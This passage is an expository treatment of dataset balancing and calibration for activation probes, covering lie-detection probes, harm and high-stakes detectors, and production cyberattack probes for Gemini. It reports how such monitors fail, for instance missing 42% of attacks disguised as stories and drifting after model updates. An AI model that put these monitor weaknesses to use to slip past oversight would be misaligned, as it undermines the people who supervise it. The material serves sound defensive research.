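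When a combination has no match, a researcher can accept a looser one. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares groups of tokens that share a meaning against random tokens matched on six properties, including frequency and length, and relaxes the match if a bin is empty. Relaxing the match preserves the sample size but brings back some imbalance in the rarest combinations, so it is worth recording how often this happens and rechecking the balance.

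### Controlling length without discarding texts

Another option is to pad the shorter texts. *Rift* (2026) describes a lie-detection score based on the rank of a prompt's activations, roughly the number of independent directions they span. Longer prompts tend to have a higher rank, and the prompts that asked for lies were longer because they contained role-play instructions. The researchers added repeated "Note:" tokens to the start of the honest prompts until the lengths matched. On 20 geographical facts, padding raised the average honest score from 0.160 to 0.179, which closed about a quarter of the gap to the average of 0.238 for lies. The score still separated the two groups perfectly.

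*Rift* attributes the remaining gap to deception. But repeated tokens may raise the rank less than an equally long instruction made of different words, and the padding appears only in honest prompts. A fairer control would put role-play instructions of equal length in both the honest and deceptive prompts, such as playing a geography teacher who answers correctly in the honest prompt and incorrectly in the deceptive one.

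Truncation has different drawbacks. If a researcher cuts every text after its first 20 tokens, the probe can't use later evidence, and a statement that is still incomplete at token 20 may not yet be true or false. Reading the probe at token 20 of the full text has the same effect in most language models, because they process text from left to right and the activation at that token doesn't depend on anything that follows. Cutting only the long texts also creates a new cue, because short texts usually end with a period and cut ones often end in the middle of a sentence.

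If researchers write their own prompts, the best way to balance length is to make the prompts equally long from the start. In *Fresh in Memory*, all the aliases in an experiment had the same number of tokens, and all the test questions used the same template. Every alias therefore began and ended at the same token position, and no examples had to be discarded.

Probes that combine scores from many tokens can still respond to length. If token scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the highest of 10 averages about 1.5 and the highest of 100 averages about 2.5. A probe that takes the maximum therefore tends to give longer texts higher scores, even when its direction is unrelated to length. Averaging over tokens avoids this shift, but the scores of short texts are then more variable than those of long texts.

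Researchers can also remove length from the activations. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) trains probes to distinguish claims with specious research methods from claims with plausible ones. The specious claims were shorter, and length alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.81 within subject areas. The researchers used regression to find the direction that best predicted length, removed it from the activations and retrained the probes. The average AUROC on new subject areas fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

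The paper concludes that the activations contain substantial information beyond length. That is plausible, but removing one direction leaves in place any curved function of length that the model encodes along other directions. Removing it may also discard part of the real difference between the claims, since the regression can pick up anything that correlates with length. The 0.79 could therefore overestimate or underestimate what the probe learned apart from length.

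### How much data matching discards

Suppose both classes have the same bell-shaped distribution of lengths, apart from a shift of *d* standard deviations. If the classes are equally large, exact matching can keep at most a share of

2Φ(−*d*/2)

of each class, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The examples it keeps are centered halfway between the two classes.

| Shift in standard deviations | AUROC of length alone | Largest share kept | Average distance of kept examples from their class mean |
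|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 80% | 0.25 standard deviations |
| 1 | 0.76 | 62% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 32% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 13% | 1.5 |
| 3.55 | 0.994 | 8% | 1.8 |

The last row has the same AUROC as Nabi's first comparison. Matching lengths in that comparison means choosing unusually short math problems and unusually long factual questions. When the confound is stronger, matching therefore discards more data and makes the remaining data less typical of the texts the probe will be used on.

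Balancing several nuisance variables at once multiplies the number of examples needed. Ten topics, two polarities, five length bins and three sources give 300 strata and 600 cells, so a crossed dataset with ten examples per cell needs 6,000 examples. Finding them in natural text can mean labeling far more texts than that. If only 5% of the texts are negated and everything else is evenly spread, each negated cell contains one text in 6,000, and the researcher has to label 60,000 texts to find an average of ten per negated cell.

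Training sometimes requires fewer than ten examples per cell. A dataset with one example in each of the 600 cells is crossed, and the noise in the difference in means depends on the total number of examples, not the number per cell. Testing requires more examples per cell. If a probe classifies 90% of a cell correctly, an accuracy estimate from ten examples has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to 3 points takes 100 examples per cell, or 60,000 in all.

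### An older problem in psycholinguistics

Psycholinguists study how people process language, often by comparing groups of words. To test whether people recognize common words more easily than rare ones, researchers need common and rare words that match in length and many other properties. Cutler (1981) asked in *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance* whether researchers would still be able to run any psycholinguistic experiments in 1990.

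In *What do we know about psycholinguistic effects?*, Lewis and Vladeanu (2006) describe a worry that the list of variables to control was growing too fast. They report that research continued mainly because researchers picked a few variables and ignored the rest. That choice could change the conclusions. In one study of how quickly people name Japanese characters, the age at which people learn a word appeared to have an effect, but the effect disappeared when other researchers added familiarity to the analysis. Researchers who build probing datasets also have to choose which variables to control.

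Software has since made the selection easier. *SOS! An algorithm and software for the stochastic optimization of stimuli* notes that most researchers were still choosing words by hand. SOS starts with a random selection and makes random swaps that improve the match. Boland et al. (2013), in *Picking Items for Experimental Sets*, used integer programming, which searches for the best selection under explicit constraints. Taylor, Beith and Sereno (2020), in *LexOPS*, wrote a program for factorial designs, which correspond to crossed datasets. The program picks a word at random from one cell and looks for a match in every other cell. If any cell has no match, it discards the word and tries another.

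Better software doesn't make the matched words representative. Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues tested this in *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* (2019), using 1,081 words that people had tried to recognize through background noise. For each of three properties, they made 5,000 selections, each with 50 low-value words and 50 high-value words. Word frequency, tested without matching on anything else, had a statistically significant effect on recognition in 73% of the selections. With frequency matched, the number of similar-sounding words had a significant effect in 54%.

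The third property was how often a word's similar-sounding neighbors also sound like each other. Earlier studies with matched words had found that it made recognition harder. But when Liben-Nowell and colleagues matched the words on both of the other properties, its effect was significant in only 2% of the selections, and in most of those it helped recognition. They could also make each of the three properties appear to help or hurt recognition by using the known results to choose words.

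They recommend random samples of words and regression, which missed real effects about a third to half as often. Some of that advantage comes from not splitting a continuous property into high and low, so it doesn't carry over to labels that are already binary, such as truth. But a probe's results also depend on which matched subset is selected. A researcher can measure this by training probes on several matched subsets and comparing their directions and test scores.

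### Natural text and generated text

Matched examples can also be strange. Taylor and colleagues describe a search for a word to replace "butterfly" in "The man had never seen such an enormous butterfly before." The new word had to be the same length, similar in frequency and concreteness, and learned at a later age. LexOPS found "satellite", "orchestra", "champagne" and "machinery". Taylor and colleagues would probably choose "satellite" as the closest match that fits the sentence, while "such an enormous champagne" would be well matched but odd.

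Truth datasets have a similar difficulty with true negated statements. People rarely write "Paris is not in Peru", because nobody has suggested that it is. A template can produce thousands of such sentences, but if the researcher uses it only for the true negated cells and fills the others with natural text, the template's wording predicts truth among negated statements. Using the template for both labels in every stratum avoids this, although the sentences may still be unlike those the probe will encounter later.

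Having a language model write the missing examples raises the same issue, as with the chat messages that DeepSeek-V3 rewrote. Devbunova also changed which messages were in the dataset by first sorting them by task and then rewriting only those that could sensibly become benchmark questions. A cell filled this way can therefore differ from the others in both style and content.

Constructed text can still separate variables that usually occur together. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) tests syntax probes on sentences that systematically vary the distance between related words and the depth of nesting. Both strongly affected the probes' accuracy, as they had in ordinary English. This agreement is good evidence that the artificial wording doesn't cause the effect.

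### How much generated data a probe needs

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models. The probes detected high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that followed the user's instruction. Each concept had four to six kinds of test conversation. For example, the instruction tests included unnecessary refusals and answers that contradicted a document the user had supplied.

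Checkervarty measured the half-gain size, the number of training examples a probe needs to make half of its eventual improvement. The table gives medians for probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT.

| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, generated data of the kind tested | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Half-gain size, generated data of all kinds | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| AUROC when trained on one generated kind and tested on the others | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
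| Eventual AUROC, generated data of the kind tested | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Eventual AUROC, real data of the kind tested | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Within a single kind of conversation, all three concepts needed few examples. Instruction-following needed many more overall because examples of one kind taught the probe little about the others. Checkervarty proposes a rule for how much larger the half-gain size is with all kinds mixed than with a single kind:

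*R* = 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*),

where *K* is the number of kinds and *T* is the AUROC when a probe trains on one kind and classifies the others. If the probe transfers perfectly, *T* is 1 and so is *R*. If it performs at chance on other kinds, *T* is 0.5 and *R* equals *K*. The rule came within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of 14 test sets with real data, and for 8 of 13 with generated data.

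These numbers measure accuracy, not whether a probe ignores nuisance variables. All the instruction tests and three of the four harm tests pair a good and a bad reply to the same prompt, so a probe can't tell them apart by topic alone. The high-stakes tests have no such pairs, so high-stakes probes may have learned quickly partly because topic was an easy cue. High-stakes and harm probes come within a few hundredths of their plateau with 80 examples, but that few examples would leave most of the 600 cells in the earlier design empty.

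The last two rows of the table show that probes trained on generated examples leveled off below those trained on real ones as the dataset grew, especially for instruction-following. Sometimes more data lowered performance. With a general prompt that did not describe the test conversations, instruction data from Llama-3.3-70B gave an average AUROC of 0.78 with 80 examples and 0.71 with 590. The probe may have learned more patterns specific to the generator as examples were added.

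### Ways to economize

A researcher can leave out many strata and still balance the rest. Statisticians call this a fractional design. In the example with 300 strata, 30 are enough for every topic to occur equally often, and likewise every polarity, length bin and source. With ten true and ten false examples per stratum, the dataset needs 600 examples instead of 6,000. The label remains independent of every combination of nuisance values in the data, and the difference in means contains no interaction between truth and any single nuisance variable.

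Interactions between truth and pairs of nuisance variables can remain, for example if the model represents truth differently for negated history statements. Choosing strata so that each pair of values appears equally often removes these too, but this isn't always possible with a subset of the strata. Here the number of strata would have to be a multiple of 50 for topic and length, 30 for topic and source, and 20 for topic and polarity. The smallest such number is 300, which is the full design. With two sources instead of three, 100 of the 200 strata would be enough.

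It is important to drop whole strata rather than individual cells, because keeping only the true statements in some strata and only the false ones in others would let the combination of nuisance values predict the label perfectly. These results come from algebra, and how much the remaining interactions matter depends on the model. The experiments on XORs suggest that most combinations of features are weaker than the features themselves, which favors fractional designs.

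Balancing the strongest variables first also saves data. A researcher can train a small classifier on each nuisance variable alone and rank the variables by AUROC on held-out examples. The ranking should include vocabulary and source, as Nabi's results show. After matching had reduced the AUROC of length to 0.66, a classifier using counts of individual words still reached 0.99, so matching length more closely would have helped little until each dataset supplied both labels. The researcher should repeat the ranking after each step, because balancing one variable can unbalance another.

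A third way to reduce the work of balancing is to mix balanced and natural data. Suppose a researcher has 400 natural statements, where 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones are affirmative, and adds 400 statements from a crossed dataset. In the toy model, the difference in means changes from u + 0.6v to u + 0.3v, so adding the crossed statements halves the confound. Reweighting the mixture removes the rest and gives an effective sample size of 728, compared with 256 for the reweighted natural statements alone and 400 for the crossed ones alone.

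Experiments give some support for mixing. When LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network, a quarter of the usual number of worst-group examples gave two-thirds of the improvement. Mixing generated data from different language models is less reliable. Checkervarty found that it helped probes for high-stakes situations, made no difference to probes for harm and made probes for instruction-following worse.

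Exact matches that are too scarce for training may still be enough for a test. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) examines probes that estimate how many propositions a sentence contains. Token count alone had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the reference counts, higher than that of two of the three probes. The researchers then tested the methods on pairs of sentences with the same number of tokens, where length can't help. The probes scored 0.67 to 0.71 on these pairs, where chance is 0.5, while an established rule-based counter scored 0.42.

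## Probe probabilities when positives are rare

Balanced datasets usually contain as many positive examples as negative ones, but positives can be far rarer in use. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests will give probabilities of harm that are much too high. The share of positives in a population is its *base rate*. A probe is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 90% of the requests with a score of 0.90 are harmful. A change in the base rate makes a calibrated probe miscalibrated, even if the probe has learned exactly the right direction.

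### Correcting for the base rate

By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a text with activation *h* is positive are

log [*P*(*y* = 1 | *h*) / *P*(*y* = 0 | *h*)] = log [*p*(*h* | *y* = 1) / *p*(*h* | *y* = 0)] + log [*P*(*y* = 1) / *P*(*y* = 0)].

The first term on the right depends only on the distribution of activations within each label. If that distribution is the same in training and in use, only the last term differs. Let τ be the share of positives in the training data and π the base rate in use. The corrected log-odds are then

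log-odds in use = log-odds from the probe + log(π/(1 − π)) − log(τ/(1 − τ)).

Reducing the share of positives from 50% to 0.1% lowers the log-odds by 6.9. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of 2.2. Subtracting 6.9 gives −4.7, a probability of 0.009. A text needs an original score of 0.999 to have a corrected probability of 50%.

The shift is the same for every text, so it doesn't change their ranking or the AUROC. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that a probe's probabilities are right.

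The formula assumes that the original scores are calibrated on balanced data. A lightly regularized logistic probe is often miscalibrated on separable data, because its coefficients keep growing during training and make its probabilities too extreme. For example, if 0.1% of inputs are positive and the probe's log-odds are twice as large as they should be, the formula corrects a score of 0.999 to 50%, but the right answer is about 3%. The usual remedy is Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept to the scores on held-out data. Platt scaling also turns the scores of a difference-in-means probe into probabilities.

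### Evidence from medical risk models

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested how class balancing affects logistic regression. They used data on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian or nearby tumors, about 20% of them malignant. They balanced the training data by discarding benign cases, duplicating malignant ones or creating new malignant ones by interpolation. They measured the calibration intercept, the constant that must be added to a model's log-odds to make its probabilities right on average. The table compares this intercept with the shift the formula predicts. The simulation results are medians.

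| Test data | Positives | Predicted shift | Intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumors | 21% | −1.34 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| Simulation | 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Simulation | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulation | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Balancing did not improve the ranking of patients. The AUROC for tumors was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without it, and discarding cases often lowered the AUROC in the simulations. The balanced models detected more malignant tumors at a threshold of 0.5, but lowering the original model's threshold had much the same effect. Refitting only the intercept on the original data brought the median intercepts in the simulations back to between −0.07 and 0.03.

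These results are a good reason not to balance the classes for its own sake, but they aren't evidence against balancing nuisance variables, which the study did not attempt. Joint balance doesn't require equal classes, so a researcher with 100 positives and plenty of negatives can keep ten negatives for each positive in every stratum. This reduces the noise variance in the difference in means by 45% compared with keeping only 100 negatives.

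### Why joint balancing needs a correction for each stratum

Joint balancing breaks the assumption behind the single shift. If *z* is a text's stratum, the distribution of activations within a label is

*p*(*h* | *y*) = Σ_z *p*(*h* | *y*, *z*) *P*(*z* | *y*).

Balancing changes *P*(*z* | *y*), the mix of topics, lengths and other nuisance values within each label. The activations of harmful texts as a group therefore have a different distribution in the balanced data than in use. If the researcher samples at random within each cell, *p*(*h* | *y*, *z*) stays the same, so the correction works separately in each stratum:

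log-odds in use = log-odds from the probe + log(π_z/(1 − π_z)) − log(τ_z/(1 − τ_z)),

where π_z and τ_z are the shares of positives in stratum *z* in use and in training. The probe's scores must also be calibrated within each stratum of the balanced data, which may require a separate intercept for each.

Suppose 2% of requests are about weapons, and 4% of those are harmful, compared with 0.02% of other requests. The overall base rate is then about 0.1%. The table shows the corrected probabilities for a score of 0.90, assuming half of the training examples in each stratum were harmful.

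| | Base rate | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 4% | 27% |
| Other topics | 0.02% | 0.18% |
| Single correction for all requests | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Unlike the single shift, this correction changes the ranking of texts from different strata. A weapons request with an original score of 0.05 now ranks above a request on another topic that scored 0.90. Topic predicts harm in this population, and balancing deliberately removed that information. The correction restores it as a list of base rates that the operator can inspect and update. Whether to apply it depends on the probe's purpose. An operator who doesn't want to treat every question about weapons with suspicion should leave topic out of the decision and accept that the resulting probabilities are averages over topics.

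*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this information helps. Its method trains a classifier to predict the label and the nuisance value together. It then multiplies the predicted probability of each combination by the ratio of that combination's share in use to its share in training, and adds up the results for each label. Because it sums over the nuisance values, the method works even when the stratum of a new text is unknown.

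Their chest X-ray experiment closely resembles probing, since they fitted logistic regression to 1,376-dimensional embeddings from a pretrained network. The label was fluid around the lungs, and the nuisance variable was the patient's sex. Sex and disease were strongly correlated in the training data, and they tested the classifiers on 21 populations with different correlations. Classifiers trained to ignore the correlation had about the same AUROC on all 21 populations. The adapted classifier matched them when sex and disease were independent, and did better when the two were correlated in either direction.

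On the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, adaptation averaged 82.6% accuracy, compared with 72.2% for subsampling to equal cells and 82.7% for ordinary training. On CivilComments, ordinary training did better than adaptation, at 88.0% against 85.0%. The adaptation method also estimated the shares in use from unlabeled data, with at most 512 X-rays at a time, and about half of the X-rays showed the disease. If only one text in a thousand is positive, a sample of 512 contains no positives 60% of the time.

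### Estimating an unknown base rate

Unlabeled texts can reveal the base rate if the probe's error rates are known. The share of texts that a probe flags is

*f* = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR,

where TPR is the true-positive rate (the share of positives flagged) and FPR is the false-positive rate (the share of negatives flagged). Solving for the base rate gives

π = (*f* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) traces this approach to work by Vucetic and Obradovic. In 2018, Lipton and colleagues introduced black-box shift estimation, which extends the approach to many classes by inverting the classifier's confusion matrix.

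The method works poorly when positives are rare. Suppose a probe has a TPR of 43% and an FPR of 1%, and the true base rate is 0.1%. It flags 1.04% of texts, nearly all of them wrongly. With 100,000 texts, sampling error alone gives the estimate a standard error of 0.08 percentage points, almost as large as the base rate. If the FPR is really 1.1% rather than 1%, the estimate is 0.34%, more than three times too high, and if the FPR is really 0.95%, the estimate is negative.

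In 2002, Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses the probabilities themselves. It starts from the base rate in the training data, corrects every text's probability, and takes the average corrected probability as the new base rate. It repeats these steps until the estimate stops changing. The procedure is a form of *expectation maximization* (EM), a general method for fitting models with unobserved variables.

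*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) proves that the function EM maximizes is concave, so EM can't get stuck at a poor local solution. In the paper's image experiments, EM did better than black-box shift estimation if the classifier was calibrated first. Adjusting only the slope of the log-odds was not enough, because it left some classes with probabilities that were too high or too low on average. Also fitting an intercept for each class, which for two classes amounts to Platt scaling, gave the best results.

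*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes EM and the confusion-matrix approach as the state of the art among methods that need only a classifier's outputs, but notes that EM requires full calibration and a reasonably accurate classifier. Calibration on a balanced set is a weak guarantee when positives are rare, because a few more high-scoring negatives than expected look just like a few positives. No correction can recover positives that an earlier filter has removed. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) shows a version of this problem in a simulation where a first step narrows down the possible labels. The EM estimate got worse as that step excluded the correct label more often.

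Sometimes the operator already has a base rate in mind and only wants to check it. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) describes a test for this. For each newly labeled text, the operator divides the corrected probability of the observed label by the uncorrected one, then multiplies the ratios. If the uncorrected probabilities are right, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, however often the operator checks it.

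Choi tested the method on simulated regression problems, but it also applies to a binary probe. Nine negatives with an original score of 0.3 would be enough to confirm a correction to 0.1%, but they would also confirm a correction to 1%. The test therefore supports the direction of a correction much better than its size.

### A probe for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm. When they asked GPT-4o directly for examples, the examples relied too much on particular words. So they first had it write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same topic and kind of user. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the two messages as similar as possible. Tone, length, language and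 style varied across the dataset.

The team filtered the messages using GPT-4o's own ratings. They dropped messages with a stakes score of 4 to 7 out of 10, those with low confidence, and those dominated by telltale words such as "minor" or "trivial". A word-count classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data. The probe also reacted to single words. It flagged a question about fetching a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not when the word "emergency" was removed.

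The test data came from six outside datasets, including medical notes, social media posts and conversations with tool-using assistants. GPT-4o labeled these texts too, and the team again removed ambiguous ones and sampled equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes texts. The main probe had an average AUROC of about 0.92. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes texts, and the best language model used as a classifier detected 55%.

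On test sets with 50% positives, the probes' calibration curves lay mostly above the diagonal, which means that more texts were high-stakes than the probes predicted. At a base rate of 0.1%, the log-odds shift of −6.9 would far outweigh this error, and the uncorrected probes would greatly overestimate the probability that a text is high-stakes. The direction of the calibration error on a balanced test set can therefore differ from its direction in use.

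The share of flags that are correct, called *precision*, is

π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

In a million requests with 1,000 positives, a probe with a TPR of 43% and an FPR of 1% flags 430 positives and 9,990 negatives, so about 4% of its flags are correct. The table gives the precision at other base rates. The last column gives an upper limit on precision for a looser threshold, because it assumes the probe detects every positive.

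| Base rate | TPR 43%, FPR 1% | TPR 55%, FPR 1% | TPR 100%, FPR 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 83% |
| 10% | 83% | 86% | 36% |
| 1% | 30% | 36% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

McKenzie and colleagues conclude that such probes can't be used alone where false positives affect users directly. They suggest using them as a first filter, perhaps with an FPR of 20% to 40%, and sending the flagged conversations to a classifier that uses more compute. If that classifier confirmed 80% of the 430 correct flags and 5% of the 9,990 false ones, 41% of the confirmed flags would be correct. The real share could be lower, because the probe and the classifier may make the same mistakes and because natural traffic includes the borderline cases that the test sets left out.

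### Thresholds in practice

Google DeepMind has used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user-facing versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. The researchers chose each probe's threshold to minimize a weighted average of error rates. Because attacks are very rare, they gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and the rate of missed attacks a weight of 5. If one request in a thousand is an attack, these weights imply that missing an attack is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 100,000 is, they imply that it is about 10,000 times as bad.

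The probe Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 42% of attacks that Gemini had disguised as stories. If one request in a thousand were a short attack and the rest were ordinary coding prompts, 12% of the probe's flags would be correct. If 5% of the harmless requests were about cybersecurity, this would fall to 8%, so the mix of negatives matters as well as the number of positives. Kramár and colleagues also found that passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the uncertainty was wide.

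Setting a threshold takes more data when the acceptable false-positive rate is lower. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number of independent negatives as

*m* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α),

where α is the highest acceptable false-positive rate and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. With δ = 5%, this is 59 negatives for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. These minimum samples put the threshold at the highest score among the negatives, which may be stricter than necessary.

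Gao calibrated thresholds with 69 negatives on data from McKenzie and colleagues. A monitor that combined activations with word features had an AUROC of 0.957, but it detected only 64% of positives at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, and 74% at one meant to allow 10%. The actual false-alarm rates were 0.7% and 2.3%, so part of the low detection came from thresholds that were stricter than intended. In an experiment with AI agents, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms were too loose and produced 18.7% to 20% on new tasks.

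False alarms also add up when a probe checks the same task repeatedly. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless task with ten checks has a 9.6% chance of at least one.

A threshold can also stop working when the developer updates the model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds for a false-positive rate of 1% and then applied the same probes to updated versions of public models. In 10 of 18 comparisons the rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the first phase, without new labels.

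### When a small natural sample is enough

A few hundred or a few thousand natural texts are usually enough to set a threshold for a given false-positive rate, because nearly all of them are negative. Calibrating probabilities takes more labels. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 texts contains no positives 37% of the time. A sample of 10,000 contains about ten, which gives the base rate a relative error of about 30%. This shifts the log-odds by about 0.3, much less than the correction of −6.9 for moving from balanced data to this base rate. The slope can come from balanced held-out data if activations within each label have the same distribution there as in natural text.

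An operator can measure precision by labeling only the texts that the probe flags. If 4% of flags are correct, labeling 200 flagged texts gives an estimate with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Estimating how many positives the probe misses requires labeling texts below the threshold too.

Recalibrating a probe with a new intercept and a positive slope doesn't change the order of its scores, so it can't fix a poor ranking. If the probe still relies on a confound, or if real attacks look different from the training examples, the operator needs new training data. Recalibrating on natural texts also doesn't show that a probe has learned the intended property, because a probe that detects only topic can be calibrated on average too.

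A single correction also becomes wrong when the mix of texts changes. In the weapons example, if the share of requests about weapons rises from 2% to 10%, the overall base rate rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, and the old correction makes the average probability too low. Separate corrections for each stratum stay valid as long as the base rates within the strata don't change.
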